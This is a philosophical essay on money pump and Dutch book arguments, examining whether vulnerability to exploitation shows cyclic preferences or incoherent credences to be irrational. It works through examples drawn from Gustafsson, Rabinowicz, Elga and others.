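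| Cup the waiter offers first | What she would choose from the other two | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| A (one lump) | B, which she prefers to C | A, which she prefers to B |
| B (two lumps) | C, which she prefers to A | B, which she prefers to C |
| C (three lumps) | A, which she prefers to B | C, which she prefers to A |

The coffee drinker always takes whatever the waiter offers first. A customer who ranked the cups without a cycle would get her favourite whatever the order. This looks very like the complaint Ramsey made just before he mentioned the cunning bettor, because the coffee drinker's choice depends on the form of the offer even though she knows which cups are available and what she will do later. Something similar happens in committees, where the order of the votes can determine the result. Gustafsson notes that voting theorists had a construction like the Upfront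 Money Pump by 1983.

A defender of benign cycles can reply that if all three cups are equally worth choosing, it doesn't matter that the waiter's order settles which one she gets. People often let chance decide between things they like equally well, and we don't fault them for it.

But suppose the waiter adds A⁻ and offers it first, then B, then C. This is the Upfront Money Pump. She again takes the first thing he offers, but this time she can't say that it was as good a choice as any. If he had offered all four options at once, she would have ruled out A⁻, at least if she followed the Uncovered-Choice Rule. Gustafsson also mentions a more permissive rule, from the political theorist Thomas Schwartz, that would let her choose A⁻ from the four. I doubt that this helps, because she would then have to say that it is reasonable to pay for a cup of coffee when she could have the same cup for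 free.

So the fault seems to be there whether or not she meets an exploiter. Her choices depend on how the options come to her, and for some sets of options the difference matters by her own judgment. Unlike the argument about the dean's desk, this doesn't assume that it is wrong to take an option whenever one prefers another, but it does assume that she chooses at each point by her preferences among whatever is left. A critic can say that this is the sensible way to choose, and that it never leads anyone with an orderly ranking to pay for what she could have kept. Someone who wants to keep her cyclic preferences will say that she should give up this way of choosing instead.

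### Beliefs about what is better

Cyclic preferences would most closely resemble the football fan's contradictory opinions if they involved contradictory beliefs. Suppose that to prefer A to B is to believe that A is better than B. "Better than" seems to work like "taller than". If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, and the philosopher John Broome has argued that this follows from what such comparisons mean. Someone with cyclic preferences would then have three beliefs that cannot all be true, however good her grounds for each.

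The 1955 paper contains a trace of this reading. In a passage Piper quotes, Davidson and his colleagues describe a man who thinks that neighbouring items in a long series are equivalent, and who will exchange the first item for the last through a succession of even swaps. They say that these swaps are inconsistent with his belief that the first is better than the last, even though he hasn't paid anybody.

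Some cycles do look like this. Gustafsson mentions one from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist:

- In the first population, a large number of people have excellent lives.
- The second contains the same people with the same lives, plus very many others whose lives are barely worth living.
- In the third, everybody from the second has a life slightly better than the worst lives there, and there is more well-being overall.

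Many people prefer the second population to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. They are trying to judge which outcome is better, whereas the coffee drinker is expressing a taste. Philosophers call the result the Mere Addition Paradox because most of them assume that one of the judgments must be mistaken. A few have concluded instead that "better than" can be cyclic.

The coffee drinker is harder to accuse of inconsistency on this basis. She need not believe that three lumps are better than one in a sense that commits her to a ranking. If Rabinowicz is right that a preference is a judgment about which option would be worth choosing from a pair, her three preferences are about three different choices, and they can all be correct. So whether a cycle is a contradiction depends on what sort of judgment a preference is, and philosophers disagree about that. The money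 pump can't settle this, because it works equally well on someone with cyclic tastes and someone with cyclic beliefs about what is better.

### Is the pump redundant?

If the critic can show independently what is wrong with cyclic preferences, he doesn't need the money pump. Once we know that the coffee drinker has contradictory beliefs, it adds nothing to say that she could also lose money. If he can't show it independently, it is unclear what the pump is supposed to be a symptom of.

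Gustafsson accepted the first half of this in 2013, at least for the pump that works by a series of trades. If the argument about the dean's desk succeeds, he reasoned, it no longer matters whether a candidate can escape the dean's offers by foresight or by sticking to a plan. Andreou similarly objects that if the pump relies on the principle that one shouldn't end up with an option when one prefers another, it is a complicated distraction, since that principle already rules out the cycle. The betting debate developed similarly. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce regarded the Dutch book argument as too pragmatic to justify a rule about belief, and argued directly that credences which break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be. If he succeeded, the example of the football fan's $5 is a good way to explain the result to students but isn't needed to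 justify it.

A more serious problem arises if the only thing anyone can find wrong with cyclic preferences is that they make people exploitable. In that case, "the underlying inconsistency" is just another name for being exploitable, and the symptomatic reading is the same as the pragmatic one, with all its problems.

I think the best answer is that a symptom can be good evidence before anyone has identified the fault. An accountant who finds that the two sides of the books don't balance knows there is an error somewhere, even if she doesn't yet know whether an entry is wrong or missing. The mismatch is only a sign of the error, and it may not have cost the firm anything, but it would be silly to call it redundant because she will eventually find the error. The coffee drinker's payment could similarly be evidence that something is wrong with her three preferences, taken together, without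 showing which one she should give up.

The money pump is also most useful where the direct arguments are in dispute. Someone who rejects the Weak Axiom and doubts that preferences are beliefs about goodness will be unconvinced by most of the arguments I have described, but she may well agree that something is wrong with knowingly paying for a cup she could have kept for free. She can treat this as a reason to think that one of those direct arguments, or one nobody has found yet, is right.

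Whether exploitability is a good reason to think someone's preferences are irrational depends on how rarely people with rational preferences can be exploited. Gustafsson describes a Three-Way Money Pump in which the agent first picks one of three branches, and then chooses between A⁻ and B on one, B⁻ and C on another, or C⁻ and A on the third, where the minus sign marks a worse version of an option. With cyclic preferences she will always take the worse version, although she could have had the original by picking a different branch. Gustafsson doesn't count this as proof of irrationality, because in some cases with an endless series of offers even people with clearly rational preferences have to pass up something better. He counts only the case in which an exploiter gets her to pay for what she could have kept by walking away, and he argues that people whose preferences obey expected utility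 theory can always avoid this if they look ahead.

That makes exploitability a more reliable symptom, but still not proof of a fault. An accountant can treat a mismatch as proof of an error because correct entries always balance. Exploitability would be proof in the same way only if faultless preferences never left anyone exploitable. Gustafsson's argument about expected utility covers only people with transitive preferences, and defenders of cycles say that some people without them are faultless too. To rule this out, he relies on his second principle again. Without that principle, exploitability is evidence of a fault that other evidence can outweigh, such as the good reasons that the woman with the Christmas ornaments had for each of her preferences. The betting debate already has an awkward case in the person who distrusts her future opinions, and *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012)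 rejects a well-known test for telling Dutch books against such people from those that reveal a real fault.

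## Can a rational agent be exploitable?

Philosophers have described several people who seem perfectly reasonable but can still lose money to an exploiter whose whole plan they know. If even one of them is as reasonable as she seems, the coffee drinker's payment does not by itself prove that her preferences are at fault. But such a case helps to defend cyclic preferences only if the explanation of the loss also applies to people with cyclic preferences.

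### A woman who expects to be brainwashed

Rabinowicz relies on an example about belief. Under the Principle of Reflection, a person's present credences should match the ones she expects to have later. More exactly, her present credence in a claim, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be at most x, should also be at most x. This is sensible if her later opinion will rest on better evidence, but people sometimes have reason to expect their opinions to get worse.

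Suppose a woman has good evidence for some claim, and someone may be about to brainwash her into doubting it. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her credence in the claim will drop to ½ or below. Her current credence in the claim, conditional on that drop, is ¾, because being brainwashed is no evidence against the claim. She violates Reflection, and she seems right to do so.

Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates Reflection, whether or not she has good reasons. Rabinowicz illustrates this with three bets, adapted from a 1991 paper by Christensen:

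- Today, the bookmaker sells her a bet on the drop, which costs 1 unit and pays 5. At a chance of one in five, this is fair.
- Also today, he sells her a bet on the claim, which costs 15 and pays 20. He will refund the price if the drop doesn't happen. This is fair too, since ¾ of 20 is 15.
- Later, if the drop has happened, he offers her 10 for a bet on the claim that obliges her to pay him 20 if the claim is true. Her credence is then at most ½, so she thinks the sale at least fair.

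| What happens | Bet on the drop | Bet on the claim, bought for 15 | Bet on the claim, sold for 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, claim true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Drop, claim false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| No drop | −1 | refunded | not offered | −1 |

If her credence drops, she sells for 10 what she bought for 15, losing 5. The bet on the drop spreads that loss evenly across the possible outcomes, so she loses 1 unit whatever happens.

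She can foresee this, and she could refuse to buy anything today. To remove her reason for refusing, Rabinowicz borrows a device from Brian Skyrms. If there is a drop, the bookmaker will offer to buy the bet on the claim whatever she has done before, and he adds a tiny reward for each bet she accepts. She knows that after a drop she will accept his offer. Refusing today's bets won't prevent that, and accepting them earns her two rewards, so she accepts them, knowing she will end up with less than she started with.

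The loss comes from the sale she would make after a drop. By her present credences, the bet on the claim is worth 15, so she would lose 5 by selling it for 10. She has a one-in-five chance of making that sale, so she already expects to lose 1 unit before she buys anything. Today's two bets are fair, so they only turn an expected loss into a certain one. Obeying Reflection would not help her. If she lowered her credence in the claim, given a drop, from ¾ to ½, she would refuse to pay 15 for the bet on it, and the bookmaker could no longer be sure of a profit. But she would still make the bad sale after a drop, and she would now have an opinion that goes against her evidence.

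Someone who treats exploitability as a symptom could say that it correctly indicates a fault in her later credences. But if only brainwashing could cause the drop, then in four cases out of five she is never brainwashed and never has an unreasonable opinion, yet she still loses 1 unit. So exploitability alone does not prove that the exploited person has any fault.

Rabinowicz suggests that a similar conclusion may hold for cyclic preferences, if they too can have good grounds. He concedes that the cases obviously differ, because the woman expects her opinions to deteriorate, whereas someone with cyclic preferences expects to keep the same preferences.

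### Two people with one budget

In his other example, which also draws on Christensen, nobody deteriorates. A husband and wife own things in common, but either can trade without asking the other. The wife likes lamps best, then rugs, then clocks, and the husband prefers clocks to lamps. They start with a rug. For a small fee, a dealer lets the wife swap it for a lamp. The husband then pays him to swap the lamp for a clock, and the wife pays him to swap the clock for the rug. The couple have paid three fees to end up with the rug they started with, although neither of them has cyclic preferences.

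If the couple know the dealer's plan, they can break off this series of trades, as the dean's candidate could. But the dealer can also use the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the couple own a lamp instead. The dealer asks the wife for a small fee to leave them alone. If she refuses to pay, he will offer her a rug for the lamp, and if she refuses the rug, he will offer her husband a clock for the lamp. She knows her husband would take the clock. She prefers the rug to the clock, so if she didn't pay, she would take the rug. But she would rather pay the fee and keep the lamp than have the rug, so she pays. She has knowingly paid to keep a lamp the couple already owned, and neither of them has acted irrationally.

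Rabinowicz concludes that it would be desirable for the couple to coordinate, but that rationality doesn't require it of either of them. He thinks much the same is true of one person at different times. Whether a decision is rational depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it, including what she believes she will do later. If she can't control her later choices, she has to take that into account.

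Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, also set out to rebut money pumps and Dutch books that work through a series of choices. The article *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* uses Hedden's term "time-slice rationality" for the general view behind this approach, on which every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. In later work, which Gustafsson discusses, Hedden compared a person's successive selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

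| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | A | C |
| **Row defects** | B | A⁻ |

In a prisoner's dilemma, Row ranks the results B, A, A⁻, C from best to worst, and Column ranks them C, A, A⁻, B. Each gets a result they prefer by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and end up with A⁻, although they both prefer A and could have had it. Most philosophers don't conclude that the players are irrational. If two rational people can end up with a result they both like less than one they could have had, perhaps two stages of one person's life can too.

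Gustafsson replies that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences. In the money pump, the agent's preferences stay the same, so her successive selves all agree. They also act one after another, and each knows what the earlier ones did. So they should have no trouble coordinating.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that agreement makes this difference. Even if today's self and tomorrow's self have the same values, tomorrow's self has to take today's choice as given, much as she would take another person's. She has no duty to choose so that the two choices together avoid a loss. This may well be right, but Gustafsson could accept it, since his argument targets her preferences, not her choices.

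His reply also explains the difference between the coffee drinker and the couple. If the dealer asks the wife what her husband should do when he is offered the clock, she will say that he should refuse it, so her loss comes from a disagreement with him. But suppose someone asks the coffee drinker, before the first offer, what she should do at the last two. She will say that she should take the three-lump cup (C) at the last one, because she prefers it to the one-lump cup (A), and the two-lump cup (B) at the one before that, when the alternative is C. She pays to prevent these later choices even though she agrees with all of them.

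Suppose instead that successive selves share a ranking without cycles and look ahead through a finite series of offers. They will always get the best result available to them, since earlier selves can rely on later ones to refuse a bad trade. The coffee drinker's successive selves also agree, but they agree on a cycle, so their agreement doesn't protect her. The couple and the players are therefore poor comparisons for her. A defender of cycles can still say that this only identifies the cause of her loss, which nobody doubted.

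### Offers without end

Another objection to money pumps is that they would imply that people are irrational even when nobody could criticise their preferences. Suppose a woman who likes money is offered an endless series of trades, from A to A⁺, then from A⁺ to A⁺⁺, and so on, each adding a little money. She can stop at any point and keep what she has gained, but if she accepts every offer, she has to give back all her gains and pay something extra, which leaves her with A⁻. At each point, one more trade looks like an improvement, but if she therefore accepts them all, she ends up paying for A, which she could have kept for free.

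Gustafsson gives a short proof that rationality doesn't require her to accept every offer. Suppose it did. Then, before the first offer, she could predict that she would end up with A⁻. She prefers A, so she ought to refuse the first offer, which contradicts the supposition. He reports that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that she must accept every offer if she can neither bind herself to a plan nor influence her later choices. But his proof doesn't assume that she can do either.

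This still leaves open whether she is allowed to accept them all. To rule that out, he uses a more cautious form of backward induction, which forbids an option if it could rationally lead to something worse than anything that could rationally follow from the alternative. If accepting every trade were allowed, then accepting the first could lead to A⁻, while refusing it guarantees A, so she should refuse.

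It's harder to say what she should do instead. She can't just take whatever ends the dealings soonest, because the exploiter could begin by offering to go away for a fee slightly smaller than the final penalty. Gustafsson only sketches an answer, which is that the agent should act on a reason she would still find convincing later. A plan to stop after a thousand trades fails this test, since the thousandth trade is no more special than the next one. But she should leave with A, because her reason for keeping it, that she doesn't want to pay for what she can have for free, doesn't depend on an arbitrary number.

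That is an odd place to stop, because a few trades would have made her richer. But wherever she stops, she passes up a sure gain. Gustafsson concludes that someone with impeccable preferences can be forced to pass up a gain, but never to pay an exploiter for what she already had.

The size of the loss can't explain why this difference matters, because by her own judgment, passing up a million dollars is much worse than wasting a cent. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences are irrational because they lead to losses would have trouble treating the loss of the cent as more serious. This is less of a problem on the symptomatic reading, because a small loss can be better evidence of irrationality than a large one.

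For every amount the woman could take, there is another she would prefer, and nobody thinks this makes her preferences irrational. This helps the defender of cycles by weakening the argument that the dean's candidate must be at fault because he prefers another contract to whichever he chooses. But the woman has no best option only because the offers never end. The candidate has only three contracts to choose from, and he has no best one because his preferences are cyclic.

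### A dislike of unknown odds

The most difficult case comes from a proof published this year. Suppose two urns contain red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the proportion in the other is unknown. A person can have a ticket that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the known urn is red, or one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Many people prefer the known urn, and they still prefer it if the tickets pay on black. Decision theorists call this ambiguity aversion. Daniel Ellsberg, who made such examples famous in 1961, was sympathetic to it and denied that it amounted to "throwing away utility".

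Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that vulnerability to exploitation shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. They first suppose that a person will learn whether two balls have the same colour.

| Ball from known urn | Ball from unknown urn | Known-urn ticket on red | Unknown-urn ticket on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | $100 | $100 |
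| Black | Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red | Black | $100 | $0 |
| Black | Red | $0 | $100 |

If she learns that the colours match, only the top two rows remain, and the tickets pay the same. If she learns that they differ, one ticket pays in the third row and the other in the fourth. She then doesn't care which ticket she has, assuming she has no reason to favour either row. So she prefers the known urn now, but she knows that she won't once she hears the news, whatever it is.

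If she did favour the third row, the same thing would happen with the tickets on black. When the colours differ, the unknown-urn ticket on black pays only in that row, so she would prefer it to the known-urn ticket on black. The proof assumes only that her preferences are transitive and complete, and that once she has learned something, she compares tickets only by the results still possible.

An exploiter can use this change of preference. Suppose she would give up $5 for the known urn rather than the unknown one, and she holds a known-urn ticket that carries a $1 charge. The exploiter offers to end the dealings if she accepts another $1 charge. If she refuses, he will tell her whether the colours match, and then offer to swap her ticket for one on the unknown urn with no charge. She can predict that she would accept the swap, because by then the charge would be the only difference she cared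 about. She now prefers the known urn with a $2 charge to the unknown urn with none, so she pays the extra $1, although she could have kept her ticket with its $1 charge by refusing both offers. Elga and Gustafsson describe a variant that works on people who don't look ahead.

They conclude only that ambiguity aversion is irrational if being open to a money pump is irrational. They acknowledge that a complete argument would also have to show that the preferences they approve of are not vulnerable to one, and answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

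Someone who thinks ambiguity aversion is reasonable can use the same proof to reject that inference. She can also explain why she pays. Her ticket starts with a known chance of one half. If she learns that the colours match, it will win only if the ball from the unknown urn is red, so its odds will be as unclear as those of the other ticket, and she dislikes unclear odds. Unlike the woman who expects to be brainwashed, she can't blame a later self who reasons badly, since she would only have learned something true. A critic will find it suspicious that she pays to avoid accurate, relevant information. But she can reply that this follows from her attitude to unclear odds, and that the critic has yet to say what is wrong with that attitude.

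Unless exploitability always indicates irrationality, the proof does not show that ambiguity aversion is irrational. Anyone who already accepts that premise will give up the aversion, but someone who treats exploitability as evidence of irrationality and thinks other considerations can outweigh it may keep the aversion.

Whichever is right, this case differs importantly from a cycle. The ambiguity-averse person ranks the tickets consistently at each moment, and she pays because she expects her ranking to change when she hears the news. The coffee drinker's ranking never changes. We could therefore narrow the symptom to cases where one person, with the same preferences throughout, pays over a finite series of offers for what she could have kept. None of the examples so far fits.

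The closest case is someone who can't compare an apple with an orange, and still can't if the apple costs a cent. She might swap the apple for the orange, then swap the orange for the apple and pay a cent, without ever taking something she likes less than what she gives up. Her preferences don't change, and many people would call them reasonable. But she doesn't have to make the second swap, and if she keeps the orange, the exploiter has only traded one fruit for another. Gustafsson calls such a scheme non-forcing. He thinks this person is irrational too, but he needs further principles to show it. The coffee drinker in the Upfront Money Pump has no such freedom, because her preferences determine her choice at each offer.

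### Deciding one thing at a time

On Levi's view, someone who faces a series of offers controls only her present choice, so being exploitable does not show that any of these people is irrational. The woman who expects to be brainwashed would be better off if she refused every bet, but she would have to refuse them at different times and can never make all those choices at once. Today she can only buy or refuse the bets on offer, and buying is better. Rabinowicz reports that Levi therefore saw no substance in the objection.

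This seems the right verdict on her, but it applies equally to anyone whose loss is spread over several choices, and it ignores why each of them lacks control. The brainwashed woman will have a different opinion, the wife has a husband with his own tastes, and the ambiguity-averse person will have heard some news. But the only reason the coffee drinker can't rely on herself to keep her cup is her current preferences, which she has no wish to change.

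Gustafsson understands the agent's control differently. He counts a plan as available if the agent could follow it intentionally, and he stipulates that every plan is available in his money pumps. In this sense, the coffee drinker could have kept her cup for free, since she was able to refuse each offer. But the woman who expects to be brainwashed will presumably also be *able* to refuse the bookmaker later, however much she wants to accept. She too would then seem to violate his principle that nobody should knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. The principle therefore looks too strong as it stands, though he could restrict it to people whose preferences and credences don't change for the worse without affecting his argument against cycles.

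Rabinowicz's more modest conclusion, that such arguments only show what people need if they want to decide piecemeal, applies to Reflection as well as to cycles. The freedom to decide things one at a time is valuable because considering everything together is often difficult and inconvenient, especially when the decisions are spread over time. He therefore thinks money pumps give people a stronger practical reason to have orderly preferences than they would have if all the offers came at once. But he compares this to a reason to avoid a tax, which it is sometimes better to pay. For example, the woman who expects to be brainwashed shouldn't abandon a well-supported opinion to save 1 unit.

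He had been less even-handed in 2000. He thought that a person who accepted a Dutch book with all the bets in front of her would have something deeply wrong with her, but that anyone with a little logical insight would avoid it.

His later conclusion about deciding piecemeal closely fits the case of the woman who expects to be brainwashed. If she could settle everything today, she would use her present credences to buy today's two bets, which are fair and come with small rewards, and to refuse to sell the bet on the claim after her credence in it drops. Her problem arises only because she takes the offers one by one.

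It fits the coffee drinker less well. If she could decide everything at the start, she would be choosing between A, A⁻, B and C. She could rule out A⁻, but her preferences between pairs wouldn't determine which of the other cups to take. If her cycle is benign, she has some further view about which cups are worth choosing, and deciding everything at once solves her problem too. If it is vicious, she would save the few cents but still have no good reason to pick any of the three cups.

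## What if no exploiter is ever likely to appear?

The coffee drinker, the couple and the woman who expects to be brainwashed all lose money because somebody knows their attitudes and has prepared a series of offers to match. Most people never meet anyone like that. Christensen notes that many philosophers thought the Dutch book argument a non sequitur partly because no clever bookmakers know our credences and can compel us to bet. Richard Pettigrew made a similar objection in 2020, which Gustafsson reports and tries to answer. The agent herself may think she is unlikely ever to face an exploiter.

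### Six cents a year

On the pragmatic reading, we can calculate how much this matters. Suppose the coffee drinker thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will take $60 from her, as the dean did from his candidate. Her expected loss is 6 cents a year, or $3 over fifty years. The time she would spend rethinking her tastes is probably worth more to her than that, and she may be fond of them.

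Burros's complaint that the losses may be negligible strengthens her case. If an exploiter would take only one cent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting one makes the expected loss a thousandth of a cent.

A critic can reply with the longer version of the Upfront Money Pump, which costs her over $1,000,000. At the same odds, her expected loss is $1,000 a year, which is a good reason to change almost any taste in coffee. But the odds would be lower. If she will pay only one cent more at each step, the exploiter needs about 100 million offers in reserve. He never has to make most of them, because she pays at the first, but she has to believe that he would make them if necessary. Making them all would take him more than three years at one offer a second.

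| What she expects | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheme like the dean's | 1 in 1,000 | $60 | 6 cents |
| The million-dollar pump, at the same odds | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The million-dollar pump, at longer odds | 1 in 100 million | $1,000,000 | 1 cent |
| A scheme like the dean's, if she works for him | 1 in 2 | $60 | $30 |

If keeping her preferences is worth $5 a year to her, she should keep them in the first and third rows and try to lose them in the second and fourth. Yet her preferences, and her grounds for them, are the same in every row. She can use the calculation to decide whether to try to change, much as she could use a similar one to decide whether to buy flood insurance, but it is a strange way to find out whether her preferences are consistent.

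Someone who holds the pragmatic reading could coherently accept this result and say that cycles are irrational for people who work for the dean and harmless for nearly everyone else. But Acyclicity would then be advice only for people in certain jobs, whereas the money pump argument was meant to show that it binds everyone.

Even if an exploiter appears, the attitudes he relies on may not produce the choices he needs. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives an example with credences. Someone has a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 propositions, exactly one of which must be true, so her credences add up to slightly less than 1. Suppose each credence has a 99 per cent chance of leading her to accept the matching bet, independently of the others. She will accept all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,000 times. It is hard to see what is so irrational about credences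 that would so rarely lead her to a guaranteed loss, even when a bookmaker offers her every bet.

This helps people with cyclic preferences much less. If the dean's candidate acts on each preference 99 per cent of the time, he still makes all three trades 97 per cent of the time. In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker pays only once, and she need only be fairly confident of what she would do at the next offer. A longer cycle doesn't give her many more chances to avoid paying.

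### Losing money without an exploiter

Perhaps the same offers sometimes arise in ordinary life without an exploiter. The dean's candidate could move through the jobs in his preference cycle as vacancies came up at different universities, paying a $20 application fee each time. But he wouldn't know which vacancies were coming, so we could attribute his loss to ignorance. For the loss to count against his rationality, he would have to foresee the whole series of vacancies.

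We can construct such a case. Suppose a café serves breakfast with a one-lump cup of coffee. A waiter then goes round offering to swap it for a two-lump cup, and he offers anyone who declines a final swap for a three-lump cup. The back room costs five cents more, and the waiter doesn't go there. The coffee drinker doesn't care where she sits, but if she knows the waiter's habits, she will pay for the back room, for the same reason that she pays in the Upfront Money Pump. She could have kept her cup at no extra charge by sitting at an ordinary table and declining both swaps.

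Gustafsson's ban on paying for what one could have kept refers to an exploiter's offers. Nobody in the café is trying to exploit her, but it is hard to see why that should make paying the waiter any more sensible.

Still, she loses money only if the café is arranged in just the right way. If the waiter offered three lumps before two, she would sit at an ordinary table, take the three-lump cup and lose nothing. The right arrangement must sometimes occur by chance, but we can't count on that to make her expected loss much larger than 6 cents a year.

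For credences, there may be a better way to argue without a bookmaker. *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018) rejects the direct step from exploitability to irrationality and instead combines two mathematical results. Mark Schervish showed in 1989, roughly, that certain ways of scoring credences for accuracy amount to averaging how well the credences guide a person over a large range of simple bets. Joel Predd and colleagues showed in 2009 that credences which break the laws of probability always score worse, whatever turns out to be true, than some other set that obeys them. So even if the football fan never meets a bookmaker, some other credences would serve her better on average over that range of bets, however the match ends. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* offers a similar argument, called the Bookless Pragmatic Argument.

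The 2018 piece leaves open whether the same strategy could work for preferences. The obvious obstacle is that we can score a credence in a home win against the result of the match, but there is no comparable result against which to score a preference between one lump and two. The coffee drinker can judge her preferences only by her own ranking, which, as we have seen, also ranks the possible repairs of those preferences in a circle.

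### Why the odds might not matter

On the symptomatic reading, Schick's reply to Burros, that any payment will do, is enough to answer the objection that the losses are small. The same reasoning should answer the objection that exploitation is unlikely, but only if we have some reason to think that what the agent would do in a rare situation is evidence of her preferences in every other situation.

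Gustafsson's answer relies on the second of his two principles, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. If having certain preferences *forces* a person to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The principle applies however unlikely the person is to meet an exploiter. If the coffee drinker's preferences would force her to violate a requirement in one possible situation, they would be irrational even if she lived alone and never traded with anyone.

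A principle this strong might condemn too much. Suppose a demon takes $100 from everyone whose preferences are transitive. If preferences were irrational whenever they could harm their owner, the mere possibility of this demon would make transitive preferences irrational everywhere. But the demon's victims haven't violated any requirement of rationality, because they had no way to keep the $100, whereas the coffee drinker could have kept her few cents. Now suppose the demon also sells, for $1, a pill that makes people's preferences cyclic, so that they escape the fine. Taking the pill would be rational even though it produces irrational preferences, just as it can be rational to get drunk. It wouldn't violate a requirement either, since nobody who takes it could have kept the $100 for free.

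The word "forces" raises a problem if we imagine a nastier demon, who makes anyone with transitive preferences believe contradictions. In his world, having transitive preferences leads to a breach of rationality. If that counted as forcing a breach, rationality would forbid transitive preferences. It would likewise forbid cyclic preferences if a demon targeted those instead.

So Gustafsson must mean something narrower, presumably that the preferences, together with the other requirements of rationality, leave the agent no permissible way to act. The demon's victim is in a different position because her preferences did not require contradictory beliefs. The demon could have treated people who like jazz the same way.

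Even on the narrower meaning, the principle magnifies any mistake about what rationality requires. The woman who expects to be brainwashed seemed to violate the ban on knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free. If she does, then liking money forces her to violate the ban in one possible situation, and by Preferential Invulnerability it is irrational to like money in any situation. Nobody would accept that, so the ban needs an exception for her. But we can tell that it needs one only if we already know that she is reasonable, and someone who thinks the coffee drinker is reasonable will ask for an exception too.

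*'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives a different reason to doubt that the agent's attitudes require her to lose money. If the exploitation argument succeeds, the coffee drinker's preferences are irrational. But rationality requires people to correct irrational attitudes before choosing, not to act on them. So rationality never required her to pay for her own cup, which contradicts one of the argument's premises.

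This objection works against a premise that tells everyone to act on whatever preferences they have, but the argument doesn't need a premise that strong. Suppose that her cyclic preferences are rational. Then she has no need to correct them, and she should act on them. If she does, she will pay for a cup she could have kept for free, which a rational person wouldn't do. So her preferences aren't rational. This reasoning doesn't assume that anybody should act on irrational preferences. Gustafsson makes a related reply to people who say that she could revise her preferences when she sees the exploiter coming. If she has to give up the cycle to avoid paying, then the money pump argument has succeeded.

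### No rational luck

Gustafsson says very little in favour of Preferential Invulnerability itself. He writes that the underlying idea is "there's no rational luck", meaning that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in. He compares this with the debate about moral luck that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel began in 1976. If two drivers neglect their brakes, and a child runs out in front of only one of them and is killed, it is tempting to blame both drivers equally, but also tempting to put more blame on the one who killed the child. Philosophers still disagree about this case, so the comparison explains the idea but doesn't prove it.

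*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* comes closer to giving an argument, though about beliefs rather than preferences. If someone's credences break the laws of probability, we can imagine a second person with the same credences who cares only about the money she will make from whatever bet is in front of her, and who meets a bookmaker. She is certain to lose money, although she wants as much of it as possible. If we assume that neither her desires nor her way of choosing is at fault, her beliefs must be. But whether a belief is reasonable doesn't depend on what the believer wants, or on whether someone is about to offer her a bet. So the first person's beliefs are irrational too, even if that person never meets a bookmaker.

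The last step is convincing. A bookmaker's arrival usually provides no evidence about the match, so it shouldn't make the football fan's credences any more or less reasonable.

Much the same seems true of preferences. An exploiter's arrival doesn't change how the coffee tastes, so if the coffee drinker's preferences are reasonable while she drinks alone, they ought still to be reasonable when he appears. In one way the argument works better for her than for the article's imaginary bettor. The article acknowledges a worry about the bettor, who doesn't care about her total winnings, so one may wonder why a total loss should count against her. The coffee drinker does care about what she ends up with, and she knows every offer that could follow.

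However, this shows only that the coffee drinker who meets an exploiter and the one who never does are either both irrational or both reasonable. To conclude that the one who was never exploited is irrational, we must first establish that the exploited one has irrational preferences, and not merely bad luck or a poor way of making decisions.

Gustafsson may be making a stronger claim, that a rational person must be able to satisfy every requirement of rationality in any situation. If the coffee drinker satisfied them all on her island and then violated one in the café, her rationality would depend on where she was. To avoid this, we would have to say that she was already violating one on the island.

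But people's rationality does seem to depend on their situation in some respects. Suppose a man would panic in a burning building and run back for his hat. If he is never caught in a fire, he never does anything so foolish. We can say that he had this weakness all along and was lucky to avoid its consequences. This description is right because we already know that panic is a weakness. Whether it also fits the coffee drinker depends on whether her preferences are the source of the trouble, as panic is in his case.

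If vulnerability to exploitation matters as a symptom of irrationality, the amount a woman with cyclic preferences can expect to lose is irrelevant, as Gustafsson wants. But the idea that there is no rational luck implies only that if a woman who meets an exploiter and pays is irrational, so is a woman with the same preferences who never meets one. A defender of cycles will dispute that the woman who pays is irrational.

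### Preferences that no choice could test

Preferential Invulnerability applies only to possible situations, and for some cycles a money pump may be impossible.

Gustafsson discusses a man who would rather stay at home than go to Rome and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, but thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the only alternative is mountaineering. Like Maurice's, his preferences don't form a cycle if staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering count as different options.

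Now suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying-at-home-when-the-only-alternative-is-Rome. That makes his preferences cyclic, but nobody can offer him this choice, because if he can go mountaineering, Rome isn't the only alternative. Gustafsson calls preferences like this non-practical, and an exploiter can't use them.

His answer is that the man cannot reasonably care about the list of alternatives for its own sake, though he can reasonably care about being a coward. So rationality requires him to be indifferent between staying at home when Rome is the only alternative and staying at home without being a coward, and we should treat the two as the same option. Someone can offer him a choice between that option and mountaineering if, for example, a doctor has told him to rest his knee, so that nobody could think him a coward for staying in. If he would still rather go mountaineering,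 he has an ordinary cycle, and the pump works on him. If he would rather stay at home, he never had a cycle.

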